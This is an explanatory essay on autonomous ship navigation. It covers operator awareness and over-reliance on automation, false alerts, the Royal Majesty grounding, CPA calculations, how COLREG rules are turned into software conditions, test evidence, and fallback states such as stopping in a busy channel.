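At the second level, comprehension, the software calculates the closest point of approach and displays it as a number. An officer who takes two compass bearings a few minutes apart gets a rougher answer but also learns how rough it is. If the screen shows a passing distance of 0.3 nautical miles, based on the two radar fixes in the earlier example, the uncertainty is about 550 metres, so the ships might pass 0.6 nautical miles apart or collide. An operator who sees only "0.3" may understand the situation less well than the officer with the compass, much as Endsley and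 Kiris found with their expert system.

At the third level, projection, software can extend the tracks of fifty ships at once, which nobody can do in their head. But an officer who knows the area may expect a ferry to turn at the next buoy because it does so every day, while a simple projection would show it continuing straight.

Westin and Lundberg surveyed 69 Swedish maritime pilots, the local experts who guide ships through confined waters, about the portable units they carry to predict a ship's path. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain* (Saghafian, Park and colleagues, 2025) summarises the survey, which gives some idea of how well professionals understand such projections. The pilots used the predictor often and valued it, but many had taught themselves to use it, and they had trouble detecting sensor errors. Younger and less experienced pilots trusted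 it more.

The machine may also help at every level by leaving the operator with less to do. In an experiment reported in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people operated uncrewed vehicles on an inspection task, and their awareness fell by about 20 per cent as their workload rose. Whether a lighter workload improves awareness of the sea depends on what the operator does with the spare time.

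### How researchers measure awareness

Awareness is a state of mind, so researchers have to infer it, most directly by asking the operator questions while a simulation is frozen. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter stops the simulator without warning, blanks the screens and asks, for example, where the nearest ship is, whether it has to give way and where it will be in five minutes. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's record. The method interrupts the work, relies partly on memory and covers only what the experimenter thought to ask about. In a related technique, the experimenter asks the questions while the simulation runs, which avoids the freeze but adds to the operator's workload and may draw attention to the ship in question.

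Self-ratings are easier to collect. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks participants to score several statements and combines the answers:

awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

Someone who scores 18 for understanding, 12 for demand and 15 for supply gets a total of 21. A quieter watch that cuts demand to 8 raises the total to 25, even if the person understands no more. A more serious problem is that people cannot report what they failed to notice. In a debrief after the diver-flag trials at sea, Christensen and colleagues asked, "Did you understand what the anomaly was?" An operator who had mistaken the flag for a buoy could honestly have answered yes.

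Eye tracking records where someone looks without interrupting them. Jiang, Chen and Kang (2021), in *Correlation Evaluation of Pilots' Situation Awareness in Bridge Simulations via Eye-Tracking Technology*, fitted 13 pilots with eye-tracking glasses and had each guide a simulated container ship out of Shanghai for at least 40 minutes. They split the pilots by their situation awareness (SART) scores. The seven with higher scores looked mostly out of the window, and the six with lower scores looked mostly at the electronic chart.

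That result is suggestive for anyone designing a job in which the screen replaces the window, but the evidence is weak. Gaze was related to awareness in only two of the five scenes, meeting other ships and poor visibility. Five eye measures, four areas of the bridge and five scenes allow up to 100 comparisons, and a handful would look significant by chance. Jiang and colleagues also checked the eye data against self-ratings, which have their own weaknesses, and a person can look straight at a warning without taking it in. The equipment is limited too. *Eye Tracking for Assessment of Situational Awareness in Bridge Resource Management Training* analysed 35 of the 45 recordings made in a bridge simulator.

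### Over-reliance and missed objects

Operators over-rely on a machine when they check its picture less than its reliability warrants. In 2018, Man and colleagues looked for over-reliance by having people monitor six cargo ships from shore using the electronic charts, radar and camera pictures ordinarily found on a bridge. According to Saghafian and colleagues' summary, the participants struggled to verify information, made decisions more slowly and showed more automation bias, the tendency to accept what a system displays over other evidence. Saghafian and colleagues attributed much of this to equipment that had not been adapted for use ashore, so better tools might reduce these problems.

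An automated system that works well can make operators less likely to notice what it misses. In a 1993 laboratory experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers steered and managed fuel in a simplified flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and occasionally missed a fault. The volunteers caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it kept switching between high and low. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of the missed faults. A ship's sensor system that works well for months resembles the constant condition, particularly if the operator has other work to do.

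Pointing out some objects can also make people miss others. Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and Jacob Seagull tested this in 1999 with people who searched a landscape for hidden targets while a display cued them to some of the targets. The cues helped them find the targets they expected but drew attention away from unexpected targets that had no cue. On a ship's camera image, boxes around five vessels could likewise make an operator less likely to notice a kayak without one. The participants were not mariners, and I know of no reason to expect an effect of the same size at sea, but the mechanism is general enough to be a concern.

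### Information in the line of sight

Augmented reality puts information into an officer's view of the outside world, so the officer can read it without looking down. The largest maritime experiment, reported in *Impacts of Wearable Augmented Reality Displays on operator performance* (Rowen, Grabowski and colleagues, 2019), found benefits. It recruited 211 licensed American masters, mates and pilots with an average of nearly 14 years' experience. Each took a simulated container ship into or out of New York harbour for about half an hour, as conditions went from routine to poor visibility, strong currents and failing equipment. Of these, 140 wore Google Glass, which repeated figures from the bridge displays such as heading, speed and closest point of approach. The other 71 used the bridge displays alone.

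The mariners with the glasses kept closer to the planned track and correctly answered more questions about what was around them and what it meant. They did not pass other ships at a safer distance. They took longer to reply to requests for information, a median of 6.3 seconds against 5.8, a difference Rowen and colleagues consider unimportant at the speed ships travel.

These results are encouraging and come from an unusually large group of professionals, but missing data is a serious concern. The analysis of performance and awareness included all 140 mariners with glasses but only 43 of the 71 without. If the 28 left out differed from the rest, the comparison is biased. The glasses also showed text in a fixed position and did not attach labels to the ships outside, so the experiment provides little evidence about overlays that label ships directly.

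A smaller study tested an augmented-reality interface on 17 licensed navigators and nautical students, who each completed six simulated scenarios with it and six without. With the interface, they spent just over a third as much time looking down and looked down 62 per cent less often. Their average situation-awareness (SAGAT) score did not improve significantly. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the result is a reason not to assume that navigators who look down less are more aware. In interviews for *AR me hearties*, the master's thesis behind the study, participants liked how the interface helped them find vessels but worried about clutter and trusting it too much.

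In fog, the operator may be unable to check an overlay against the view behind it. *Maritime head-up display (mHUD)* describes a two-metre ring of LEDs for use in these conditions, either on a bridge or in a remote operations centre, that shows the direction of land, buoys and traffic. A light on the ring can direct the operator to a buoy on the radar, but in thick fog the operator cannot confirm by eye that the buoy is there.

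Simpler changes to the screen can also help. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) reports simulations in which operators responded better when warnings appeared on the main chart. The operators also felt more confident in their decisions, which is useful only when the warnings are correct.

### Displays of sensor uncertainty

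One way to counter over-reliance is to show operators how uncertain each detection is. A display can draw an ellipse around each ship to mark where it might be, fade a symbol as its last detection gets older, or list the sensors that detected each object. An operator who sees that a "buoy" label is based on a single camera detection has a reason to check it.

The best evidence that showing operators a system's uncertainty helps them comes from cars. In 2013 Tove Helldin and colleagues put 59 drivers in a simulator with an automated car that had trouble driving in snow. Some of the drivers had a display of how well the car could drive itself. They took control faster when needed than the others did, although they spent more time looking away from the road, and they reported trusting the system less. They seem to have matched their attention to the car's actual performance, which is roughly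 what a designer would want. There is little evidence from ships. Going by the summaries in Saghafian and colleagues' review, none of its eight maritime studies measured whether a display of sensor uncertainty helps operators catch sensor errors.

The software can display only the uncertainty it has calculated. With the misaligned camera in the earlier example, the software would draw a small ellipse in the wrong place, and it would draw no ellipse at all for a boat it had not detected. To allow for undetected boats, the operator needs information about the water itself, such as a shaded area showing how close a small boat would have to come before the sensors could detect it in the current sea and rain.

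### Why most alerts can be false

Alerts are meant to spare the operator from checking everything. How well they do so depends on how rare real threats are.

Suppose a system tracks 10,000 objects, of which 100, or 1 per cent, are real threats. It flags 95 per cent of the threats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other objects, which gives 95 true alerts and 495 false ones. Only about 16 per cent of the 590 alerts are real. In emptier waters, where perhaps 0.1 per cent of objects are threats, the same software would give about 10 true alerts and 500 false ones, so only about 2 per cent would be real.

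An operator who spends 30 seconds on each of the 590 alerts will spend almost five hours on them, more than four of those on false alerts. About one in six runs of ten alerts contains no real threat. After a few such runs, it is natural for the operator to dismiss the next alert without looking, and this will be correct 84 per cent of the time.

James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found in 1995 that most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. If an operator did that here and picked alerts at random, the system would detect 95 of every 100 threats and the operator would look into only about 15 of them. Real operators don't pick at random, so this figure is pessimistic, but it shows that an operator can leave many detected threats unchecked.

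False alerts can also make people trust a system less when it is quiet. In a 2007 experiment with 32 students, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley compared an aid that often gave false alarms with one that often missed faults. The false alarms made participants slower to act on alerts and less willing to rely on the aid when it was quiet. Misses affected only their reliance on the aid when it was quiet.

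The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold for an alert. The cost depends on how well the software can tell threats from harmless objects. Assume that it gives each object a danger score, and that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width. With the detection rates above, a higher threshold would have these effects:

| False-alert rate | Threats flagged | Threats missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
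|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 83 | 17 | 99 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 42 | 10 | 85% |

At the strictest setting, the operator can trust nearly every alert, but the system gives no alert for 42 threats. The best row depends on whether anyone is still looking for the threats that the system doesn't flag. Better sensors would improve every row by separating the two groups of scores, but the table counts only objects that the system tracks.

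### The *Royal Majesty*

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston. The following evening, with 1,509 people aboard, it ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) is still one of the most detailed accounts of how a crew can act on a false understanding of its situation.

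About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came apart. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which took no account of wind or current. It gave a one-second series of chirps and displayed "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The receiver had a connection for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not used it.

The receiver kept sending positions to the autopilot, now marked as invalid. The autopilot's designers had expected a failed GPS to send blanks or a frozen position, and had not programmed the autopilot to read the marker, so it treated the positions as valid. Wind and sea then pushed the ship sideways at about half a knot for a day and a half, while the map on the radar screen showed it on its planned track.

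The autopilot checked the GPS position against its own dead-reckoning position and would sound an alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. But both calculations now used the same compass and speed log, so they agreed. The officers also plotted the ship's position on the paper chart every hour, but this was no better as a check because they took the positions from the GPS.

The officers had also learned to expect that losing the GPS signal would make the map jump about and set off the position alarm, as it usually had before. This time the map moved smoothly and the alarm stayed quiet. The NTSB concluded that the crew had come to rely on the alarm, which should have been a backup, and had stopped reading the status on the receiver.

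A second navigation system, Loran-C, used radio stations on land and gave the right position at the grounding site. The NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned on the voyage. The chief officer and the navigator said they had compared it with the GPS from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was making deliberate cross-checks. The second officer, who had the last watch, regarded Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed.

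On the last evening the crew had several more chances to find the error:

- At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably another buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. Glare kept him from identifying it by eye, and he accepted it because the GPS showed the ship on track.
- From about 20:30 lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on Nantucket, and ships in the traffic lanes do not normally see them. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing.
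- He never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy.
- Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water ahead. The ship ran aground at 22:25.

The depth alarm might have alerted the officers as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at zero, the setting for port. The officers were, in the NTSB's words, "sailing the map display". The master visited the bridge repeatedly, but he looked at the same map and the same plotted positions.

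The NTSB listed the second officer's failure to act among the causes, along with the design of the bridge system, the company's training and the officers' over-reliance on automation. The autopilot's manufacturer had foreseen this over-reliance and warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in supervising a system that worked faultlessly.

### What carries over to fused displays

The most important lesson for modern systems is that checks sharing an input cannot confirm that the input is correct. Several parts of a fused display may rely on the same satellite position, so they can agree even when that position is wrong.

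Operators can also explain away evidence as the officers did. When a display shows where a buoy should be, an echo in roughly that place looks like confirmation. An operator who sees a symbol labelled "buoy" and then finds a small blurred object on the camera is in much the same position as the chief officer.

This particular fault is easier to prevent now. The NTSB recommended that bridge systems compare positions from several independent receivers and warn the crew of any discrepancy. Software can do this every second, a task that would bore a person. But the United States shut down Loran-C, an independent source of positions, in 2010, and jamming or spoofing can affect two GPS receivers at once, so the second is not an independent check. A crew can also acknowledge an alarm and carry on, as the *Marco Polo*'s crew did.

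A machine lookout can also leave one small boat off a fused display that shows the coast, the ship and forty other vessels in the right places. The operator then has to find the boat in the camera image or the raw radar picture. The *Royal Majesty*'s error was easier to catch because it shifted the cruise ship's whole position by miles, so one look at the coast on a longer radar range would have exposed it. The ship also had two lookouts on deck, who reported what they saw whether or not it fitted the map. On a ship without lookouts, the operator needs images that the detection software has not filtered, and enough time to look at them.

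## How the ship decides and steers

Once the sensing software has plotted the ships nearby, the autonomous navigation system has to turn that picture into orders for the rudder and engine. It starts from a voyage plan and then repeats five steps every few seconds:

1. Risk assessment: it calculates how close each ship will come, and when.
2. Choice of manoeuvre: if a ship will come too close, it picks a new course or speed.
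3. Track following: it works out the heading that will keep the ship on the chosen path.
4. Actuation: the steering gear and engine carry out the orders.
5. Monitoring: it checks whether its own ship and the others are moving as predicted.

The voyage plan is a list of waypoints, with a speed and a permitted distance off track for each leg. A person can write the plan or software can propose it. Under the MASS Code, IMO wants the master to check and approve either kind of plan before the system can use it, and to approve any change the system makes later.

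Track following is the oldest part of the loop. Suppose the ship is 100 metres to the right of its track. A common method is to aim for a point on the track, say 600 metres ahead. The correction is about 9.5 degrees to the left, the angle whose tangent is 100 ÷ 600, and it shrinks to zero as the ship returns to the track. The autopilot sets the rudder in proportion to the heading error, and eases it as the ship starts to swing so that the ship doesn't overshoot. If wind or current keeps pushing the ship off its heading, the autopilot gradually adds rudder until it cancels the push.

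Ships respond slowly to steering and engine commands. The SOLAS convention allows the steering gear up to 28 seconds to move the rudder from 35 degrees on one side to 30 on the other, and the hull takes longer to start turning. IMO's manoeuvring standards generally allow a ship up to 15 times its own length to stop from full speed, which is 2.4 nautical miles for a 300-metre ship. The software therefore has to choose a manoeuvre minutes before its ship would meet another.

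### Calculating the risk of collision

The usual measures of risk are the closest point of approach (CPA) and the time until then (TCPA). Let r be the other ship's position relative to own ship, and v its velocity minus own ship's velocity. If neither ship changes course or speed:

TCPA = −(r · v) ÷ |v|²

CPA = |r + v × TCPA|

r · v is the product of the two eastward components plus the product of the two northward components. A negative TCPA means the ships are already moving apart.

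Suppose own ship heads north at 12 knots. A target 4 nautical miles away on bearing 045, to the north-east, heads west at 12 knots. With east first and north second, r is (2.83, 2.83) miles and v is (−12, 0) − (0, 12) = (−12, −12) knots. Then r · v is −67.9 and |v|² is 288, so TCPA is 0.236 hours, or about 14 minutes. In that time the target moves 2.83 miles west and 2.83 miles south relative to own ship, so CPA is zero and the ships collide.

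Both are motor ships and the target is to starboard, so own ship must give way. These are some of its options, assuming that it could change course or speed instantly:

| Manoeuvre by own ship | CPA (nautical miles) | TCPA (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14 |
| Turn 10 degrees to starboard | 0.35 | 13 |
| Turn 40 degrees to starboard | 1.4 | 10 |
| Turn 40 degrees to port | 1.4 | 22 |
| Slow to 6 knots | 1.3 | 17 |
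| Stop | 2.8 | 14 |

A real ship takes time to turn or slow down, so its margins would be smaller. The two 40-degree turns open the same distance, so the formula doesn't distinguish between them. Under COLREG, the starboard turn is preferable because the port turn takes own ship across the target's bow.

COLREG also keeps the two ships from cancelling out each other's turns by having one manoeuvre while the other, the stand-on ship, holds its course and speed. If own ship turned 40 degrees to starboard and the target turned 40 degrees to port at the same moment, CPA would return to zero and they would collide in 10 minutes.

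Designers choose the thresholds at which a system starts to act, such as a CPA below 1 mile and a TCPA below 20 minutes. CPA also treats a pass ahead and a pass astern as equally safe. Liu and colleagues describe an alternative, the ship domain, a protected area around own ship that other vessels should stay out of. It can extend further ahead than astern. Some researchers derive its boundary from real traffic data, and others include weather when assessing risk. Errors in the sensed position and speed affect the result whichever measure the software uses.

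### Four ways to choose a manoeuvre

Rule-based logic looks up a response to each type of encounter. For example, if a motor ship is crossing from starboard and its closest point of approach (CPA) is below 1 mile, the autonomous ship turns 40 degrees to starboard and holds that course until the other ship is past and clear. An engineer can read and check every line. Fuzzy logic replaces sharp thresholds with gradual ones. One system in the *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* combines distance, relative speed and manoeuvring ability into graded advice, from "slightly adjust" to "strongly avoid". However, designers of rule-based logic have to foresee each situation, and two rules may require different actions at once.

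The velocity obstacle method uses the ships' positions and velocities to exclude every velocity that would lead to a collision. It draws a circle around the target whose radius is the minimum passing distance, then a cone from own ship to the edges of the circle. If own ship's velocity relative to the target points into the cone, the ships will pass too close. With a 1-mile circle 4 miles away, the cone extends 14.5 degrees to each side of the target. In the worked encounter the ships have equal speeds, so the relative velocity turns half as far as own ship does, and own ship has to turn at least 29 degrees to move it out of the cone.

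*COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this developed at Texas A&M University and ABS. The software draws cones only for ships whose CPA and TCPA fall below set limits. Where the COLREGs call for a turn to one side, it allows only velocities on that side of the cone. It also covers shallow water with circles so that it can treat shoals as obstacles. It then picks the remaining velocity closest to the planned one.

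The method allows for sensor error by enlarging the cone. If the target's position is uncertain by 0.2 miles, the circle grows to 1.2 miles and the minimum turn in the worked encounter increases to 35 degrees. If no safe velocity remains, the software orders the ship to stop. The method's guarantee holds only while the other ships keep their course and speed. A ship can't change velocity instantly, so the software moves towards the chosen velocity in limited steps, and the velocities in between may lie inside the cone.

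Model predictive control allows for a ship's slowness to turn and change speed by using a mathematical model of how it responds to its rudder and engine, along with the tracks of other ships. Tor Arne Johansen, Tristan Perez and Andrea Cristofaro published an influential version in 2016 that simulates a limited set of manoeuvres. With 13 possible course changes and four speed settings, for example, the software simulates all 52 combinations. It penalises each for collision risk, for breaking COLREG and for leaving the planned route, then starts the manoeuvre with the lowest penalty and repeats the calculation shortly afterwards.

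The amount of computation is a weakness. If each plan can include a second change of course and speed, the number of futures rises from 52 to 2,704 (52 × 52). Patil and colleagues note that the load also grows with denser traffic and longer predictions. Setting the planner's penalties is also difficult, since somebody has to decide how much extra passing distance would justify breaking a rule.

In reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to manoeuvre by trial and error in a simulator. It receives the state of its own ship and the ships around it, chooses an action and gets a reward for making progress, keeping clear and following the rules. After enough practice it can respond quickly, without simulating dozens of futures each time. But it needs a lot of training data, and nobody can read the reasons for its decisions from the trained network as they could from a list of rules. Its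 training may also have included too few of the rare encounters that matter most.

*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) addresses rare encounters by searching for situations in which the ship breaks a formally stated traffic rule and using them in training. The search covers three rules that require the autonomous ship to give way, but not the duty to stand on. Finding no violations doesn't prove that none exist.

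These families overlap in practice. For instance, Patil and colleagues' optimiser depends on rule-based logic to choose which side of the cone to use.

### Turning COLREG into conditions

To follow COLREG, the software must first recognise which kind of encounter the ship is in. *Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) defines head-on and crossing encounters by three conditions. The other ship must lie within a certain sector, point within a certain range of directions, and be closing fast enough to pose a risk within a set time. All three conditions must hold throughout a short stretch of predicted movement, so that a single noisy reading doesn't trigger a turn.

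The sectors for rules 14 and 15 below are theirs. The other entries show typical ways to express the rules, whose text appears in the U.S. Coast Guard's *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*.

| Rule | What it requires | How software can express it |
|---|---|---|
| 8, avoiding action | Act in ample time, make changes large enough for others to notice, pass at a safe distance and check until clear | A minimum turn such as 30 degrees, a minimum CPA, and a penalty for repeated small changes |
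| 13, overtaking | A ship coming up from more than 22.5 degrees abaft another's beam keeps clear | Own ship is more than 112.5 degrees from the other's bow and is catching up |
| 14, head-on | Two motor ships on nearly opposite courses both turn to starboard | The other ship is within 10 degrees of the bow and heading within 10 degrees of the opposite direction |
| 15, crossing | The motor ship with the other to starboard gives way and avoids crossing ahead | The other ship is 10 to 112.5 degrees to starboard on a crossing heading; exclude courses that pass ahead of it |
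| 16, give-way ship | Take early and substantial action | A deadline for completing the turn |
| 17, stand-on ship | Hold course and speed, but act if the other ship does not | Three stages: hold, may act, must act |

In the worked example, the target is 45 degrees to starboard and its heading is at right angles to own ship's, so the encounter meets the conditions for a crossing.

The encoding also has to store the original classification of an encounter, because Rule 13 requires an overtaking ship to keep out of the way until it is past and clear. Suppose own ship overtakes a slower ship on that ship's starboard side. As own ship draws level, it enters the sector from which a crossing ship would have the right to stand on. Software that classified the encounter afresh every second would then treat the slower ship as the one that must give way.

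Sharp boundaries between situations also cause problems. An oncoming ship 9 degrees off the port bow can meet the conditions for rule 14, which requires both ships to turn to starboard, but at 11 degrees it is a crossing and own ship should hold its course. Under COLREG, an officer who is in doubt must assume a head-on situation. For software to do the same, it needs a measure of uncertainty, such as the uncertainty in the bearing. Dietrich and colleagues calculate how well each condition holds across all the positions the other ship could plausibly reach, which shows whether the classification is clear or borderline.

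Rule 17 is hard because its stages depend on another crew's intentions. The stand-on ship may act once it becomes apparent that the other ship isn't taking appropriate action, and must act once the other ship can no longer prevent the collision alone. If it acts early in a crossing, it should avoid turning to port for a ship on its port side, which was the target's mistake in the double turn above. A designer can use TCPA to switch between the stages, but TCPA doesn't show whether a give-way ship that hasn't turned 8 minutes before the closest approach is about to turn or has nobody looking out.

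### What resists encoding

COLREG doesn't define many of its terms numerically. For example, it sets no figure in metres for a "safe distance", which depends on the ships, the weather and the room available. Rule 2 also requires ships to take any precaution called for by "the ordinary practice of seamen", even when they are following the other rules, and allows them to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

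Good seamanship includes slowing down early to avoid meeting a ferry at a bend, or keeping well clear of a fishing boat's nets even when the CPA to its hull is ample. Designers can add a rule for each case they think of, but they can't write a complete list, because rule 2 covers whatever a competent sailor would have done in the circumstances. Song and colleagues also argue that autonomous ships need to incorporate seafarers' skills to navigate safely among conventional ships.

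The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* cites an analysis of 513 collisions that identified COLREG violations as the largest contributing factor. This favours software that follows the rules every time. But it also means that an autonomous ship will meet ships that break them, and a system that expects every ship to comply would handle those encounters badly.

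Different rules apply in fog. Rules 11 to 18 cover only vessels in sight of one another, which COLREG defines as being able to observe the other vessel visually. When visibility is restricted and the ships can't see each other, rule 19 applies and neither ship has the right to stand on. In the worked encounter, the target would hold its course on a clear day, but in fog both ships would have to take avoiding action if they detected a risk of collision by radar alone. They should avoid turning to port for a ship forward of the beam, unless they are overtaking it, and avoid turning towards a ship abeam or abaft the beam. A ship that hears a fog signal from ahead generally has to slow to the minimum speed at which it can still steer, and stop if necessary.

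The software therefore has to decide which set of rules applies, and in patchy fog the two ships may follow different rules. A thermal camera may also show a ship that a person at the window couldn't see. It is then unclear whether the ships are in sight of each other, since the definition contains nothing about cameras.

COLREG assigns duties between pairs of vessels, so a ship's duties can conflict when it meets several others at once. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ship that one vessel is overtaking while another crosses from starboard. The ship has to hold its course for the first vessel and turn for the second. COLREG puts avoiding a collision above strict compliance, but doesn't say which of the two duties to break. Many existing systems prioritize giving way,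 and some simulations respond to whichever conflict they detect first.

Lercher and colleagues' method ranks avoiding collisions above both giving way and standing on, but doesn't rank those two against each other. The software then looks for a set of paths, one per ship, where no ship could do better on its own ranking by changing only its own path. An owner or regulator can add further priorities, such as giving way before standing on. The researchers prove that such additions can remove solutions from the legally acceptable set but cannot add any.

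This method lets an inspector trace each broken rule to the conflict that forced it. With a single total cost, as in many predictive controllers, a small change in one weight can alter the ship's behaviour in ways that are hard to foresee. But the method requires ships to exchange proposed paths, which conventional ships have no equipment to do. The number of combinations also grows quickly, since four ships with 20 possible paths each have 160,000 joint plans.

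### What the tests of 2025 and 2026 show

Most of the published tests use simulation. Lercher and colleagues simulated seven encounters with two to four ships. Their audit found that whenever a ship broke a rule in the agreed solution, either the legal priorities had forced it to or no available path could satisfy the rule. The audit also identified every ship that departed from its agreed path. A faster method of reaching agreement typically settled in about three rounds, but sometimes needed 20 different starting points to match the best solution. Each ship committed to a complete path before the encounter began, so the tests didn't cover ships that revised their plans during the encounter.

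Patil and colleagues simulated the Imazu encounters, a standard set of multi-ship problems, and found that their method produced safe manoeuvres that complied with COLREG. The simulations test whether the manoeuvres work geometrically, but provide little evidence of how other crews would respond to them.

Independent benchmarks have started to appear for commercial software. MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026) reports that the Dutch research institute MARIN tested Robosys's navigation system in DNV's 55 benchmark traffic scenarios. These included head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters with one or more ships. MARIN added fishing vessels, randomly generated encounters and dense traffic recorded from AIS. The number of scenarios does not show how well the software performed. Even if a system passed 55 encounters drawn at random from real traffic,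 its true failure rate could still be as high as 5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Benchmark designers choose their scenarios deliberately, so a perfect score would be an even less direct measure of the failure rate at sea.

Dietrich and colleagues moved from simulation to a physical test with two model vessels, 1 metre and 2.6 metres long, in waves. Their method detected risk more reliably than a commonly used risk measure and an earlier rule monitor that didn't account for uncertainty. This is evidence that the encoding can cope with disturbed motion. But the test used predictions only 2.5 seconds ahead, while a merchant ship needs predictions many minutes ahead, which gives the other ship more time to do something unexpected.

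Mason (2026) reports in *Autonomous sailing robot completes Atlantic crossing after 127 days* that a robot 1.2 metres long crossed the ocean without human intervention. The voyage tested endurance, power management and route keeping. It is weak evidence about collision avoidance, since a vessel that size poses little risk to others and meets few ships in mid-ocean. The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping* describes a much harder setting, in which a container vessel navigated through one of Europe's busiest ports. However, a single demonstration can't establish how often the system would need help.

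The best-known trial on a large ship was an earlier one by Avikus, the navigation company in the ore-carrier study. In 2022 Avikus reported that the gas carrier *Prism Courage* had crossed from Texas to South Korea with the company's system in control for about half of the 20,000-kilometre voyage, and that the system had avoided other ships about 100 times. The crew remained aboard. The figure doesn't show how many of those encounters would have led to an accident without the manoeuvre.

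Commercial products are in use, but mostly to advise the crew. Xiang and colleagues cite DNV's assessment that decision support is the most common application, and they consider fully autonomous ships unlikely in the near term. The Maritime Executive describes most recent ventures in AI navigation as "assisted navigation" that supports the bridge team. Certification has begun for small craft. The Indian Register of Shipping certified the collision-avoidance software on a new workboat, according to *Autonomy Firm Accurate Unveils Workboat With Collision Avoidance Software*, a company announcement in The Maritime Executive. There is reasonably good evidence that software can solve well-defined encounters, but much less on how often it fails in ordinary traffic with nobody on the bridge to correct it.

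### Knowing when conditions are outside the limits

Every method works only under certain conditions. IMO calls the limits of a single system its operational design domain (ODD), and the capabilities and limits of the whole ship its operational envelope. The collision-avoidance software, for example, might have an ODD of waves up to 3 metres, visibility of at least 2 miles and no more than ten ships within 6 miles. The envelope combines the ODDs of all the relevant systems with the area where the ship may sail, the connection it needs and the division of work between people and software.

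Under the Code, a system should be able to detect whether it is within its ODD. In the simplest form, software compares measurements with a list of limits. It gets wind from an anemometer, waves from the ship's motion, traffic from the tracked ships, and the health of each sensor from that sensor's fault reports. It should alert people when a critical system is about to exceed its ODD or has already done so. A forecast or a trend, such as a fall in visibility from 5 miles to 3 in the past 20 minutes, helps it warn them in advance.

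Some limits are difficult to check because the measurement relies on the same system that is being checked. If traffic is limited to ten ships, the system can count only the ships its sensors have detected. When rain hides five fishing boats, the count falls and conditions appear to have improved. A separate measure, such as the amount of rain clutter on the radar, would give a better warning. Designers also can't set limits for conditions they haven't thought of. For example, if the software labels a diver's flag as a buoy, the error doesn't breach any limit on wind, waves or traffic.

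Leaving one system's ODD doesn't necessarily mean that the whole ship has to stop. The Code provides for several steps, which a cargo ship in worsening fog might go through like this:

1. Normal operation: all systems are within their ODDs and the ship is within its envelope.
2. Degraded state: visibility drops below the limit for camera detection. The ship slows down and relies on radar, with a remote operator keeping a closer watch. The envelope allows for this, so the voyage continues.
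3. Fallback state: the main radar fails as well. The ship can no longer stay within its envelope, so it enters a predefined state, such as holding position in open water, and notifies the people responsible.
4. Contingency plan: a thruster fails and the ship starts to drift. It has gone beyond the fallback state, so people activate a plan that might involve anchoring, calling a tug and warning nearby traffic.

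Under the Code, a ship that leaves its envelope without reaching a fallback state is in an "unsafe state". To reduce the chance of this, designers should, under the Code, define the fallback response in advance and make it testable. Depending on the risk, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time.

Independence matters because a fallback may need the equipment that has failed. For instance, if a ship leaves its envelope because it has lost satellite positioning, it can't hold position with thrusters that rely on the same satellite position. A second fallback could be to hold position using radar distances to fixed marks, or to anchor where the seabed and traffic allow.

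### Is stopping safe in a busy channel?

Stopping seems like the natural fallback, and COLREG Rule 8 requires a ship to slow down or stop if necessary to avoid a collision or gain time to assess the situation. In the worked encounter, an immediate stop would open a wider gap than any of the turns in the table. In open water with no ships close behind, stopping may well be the best response to a failure.

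Stopping can be dangerous in a busy channel. A stopped ship loses most of the flow of water past its rudder, so it can barely steer without thrusters. If wind pushes it sideways at 1 knot, it drifts about 31 metres a minute and would go from the middle of a 300-metre-wide channel to its edge in under five minutes. A ship following a nautical mile astern at 12 knots would reach it in five minutes and may not have room to stop or turn.

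Anchoring would prevent the drift but block part of the channel. Rule 9 requires ships to avoid anchoring in a narrow channel if circumstances allow, and rule 10 requires them to avoid it as far as practicable in a traffic separation scheme, the system of one-way lanes used in busy waters.

Other crews also have to understand what has happened. Under rule 18, a motor ship generally keeps clear of a vessel "not under command", meaning one that can't manoeuvre as the rules require because of exceptional circumstances. A ship that has stopped only because its cameras failed may still have a working engine and rudder, so whether it qualifies is debatable. Other crews can't be expected to treat it as not under command until it shows the right signals. It also counts as under way while it drifts, so stopping doesn't release it from the duty to give way.

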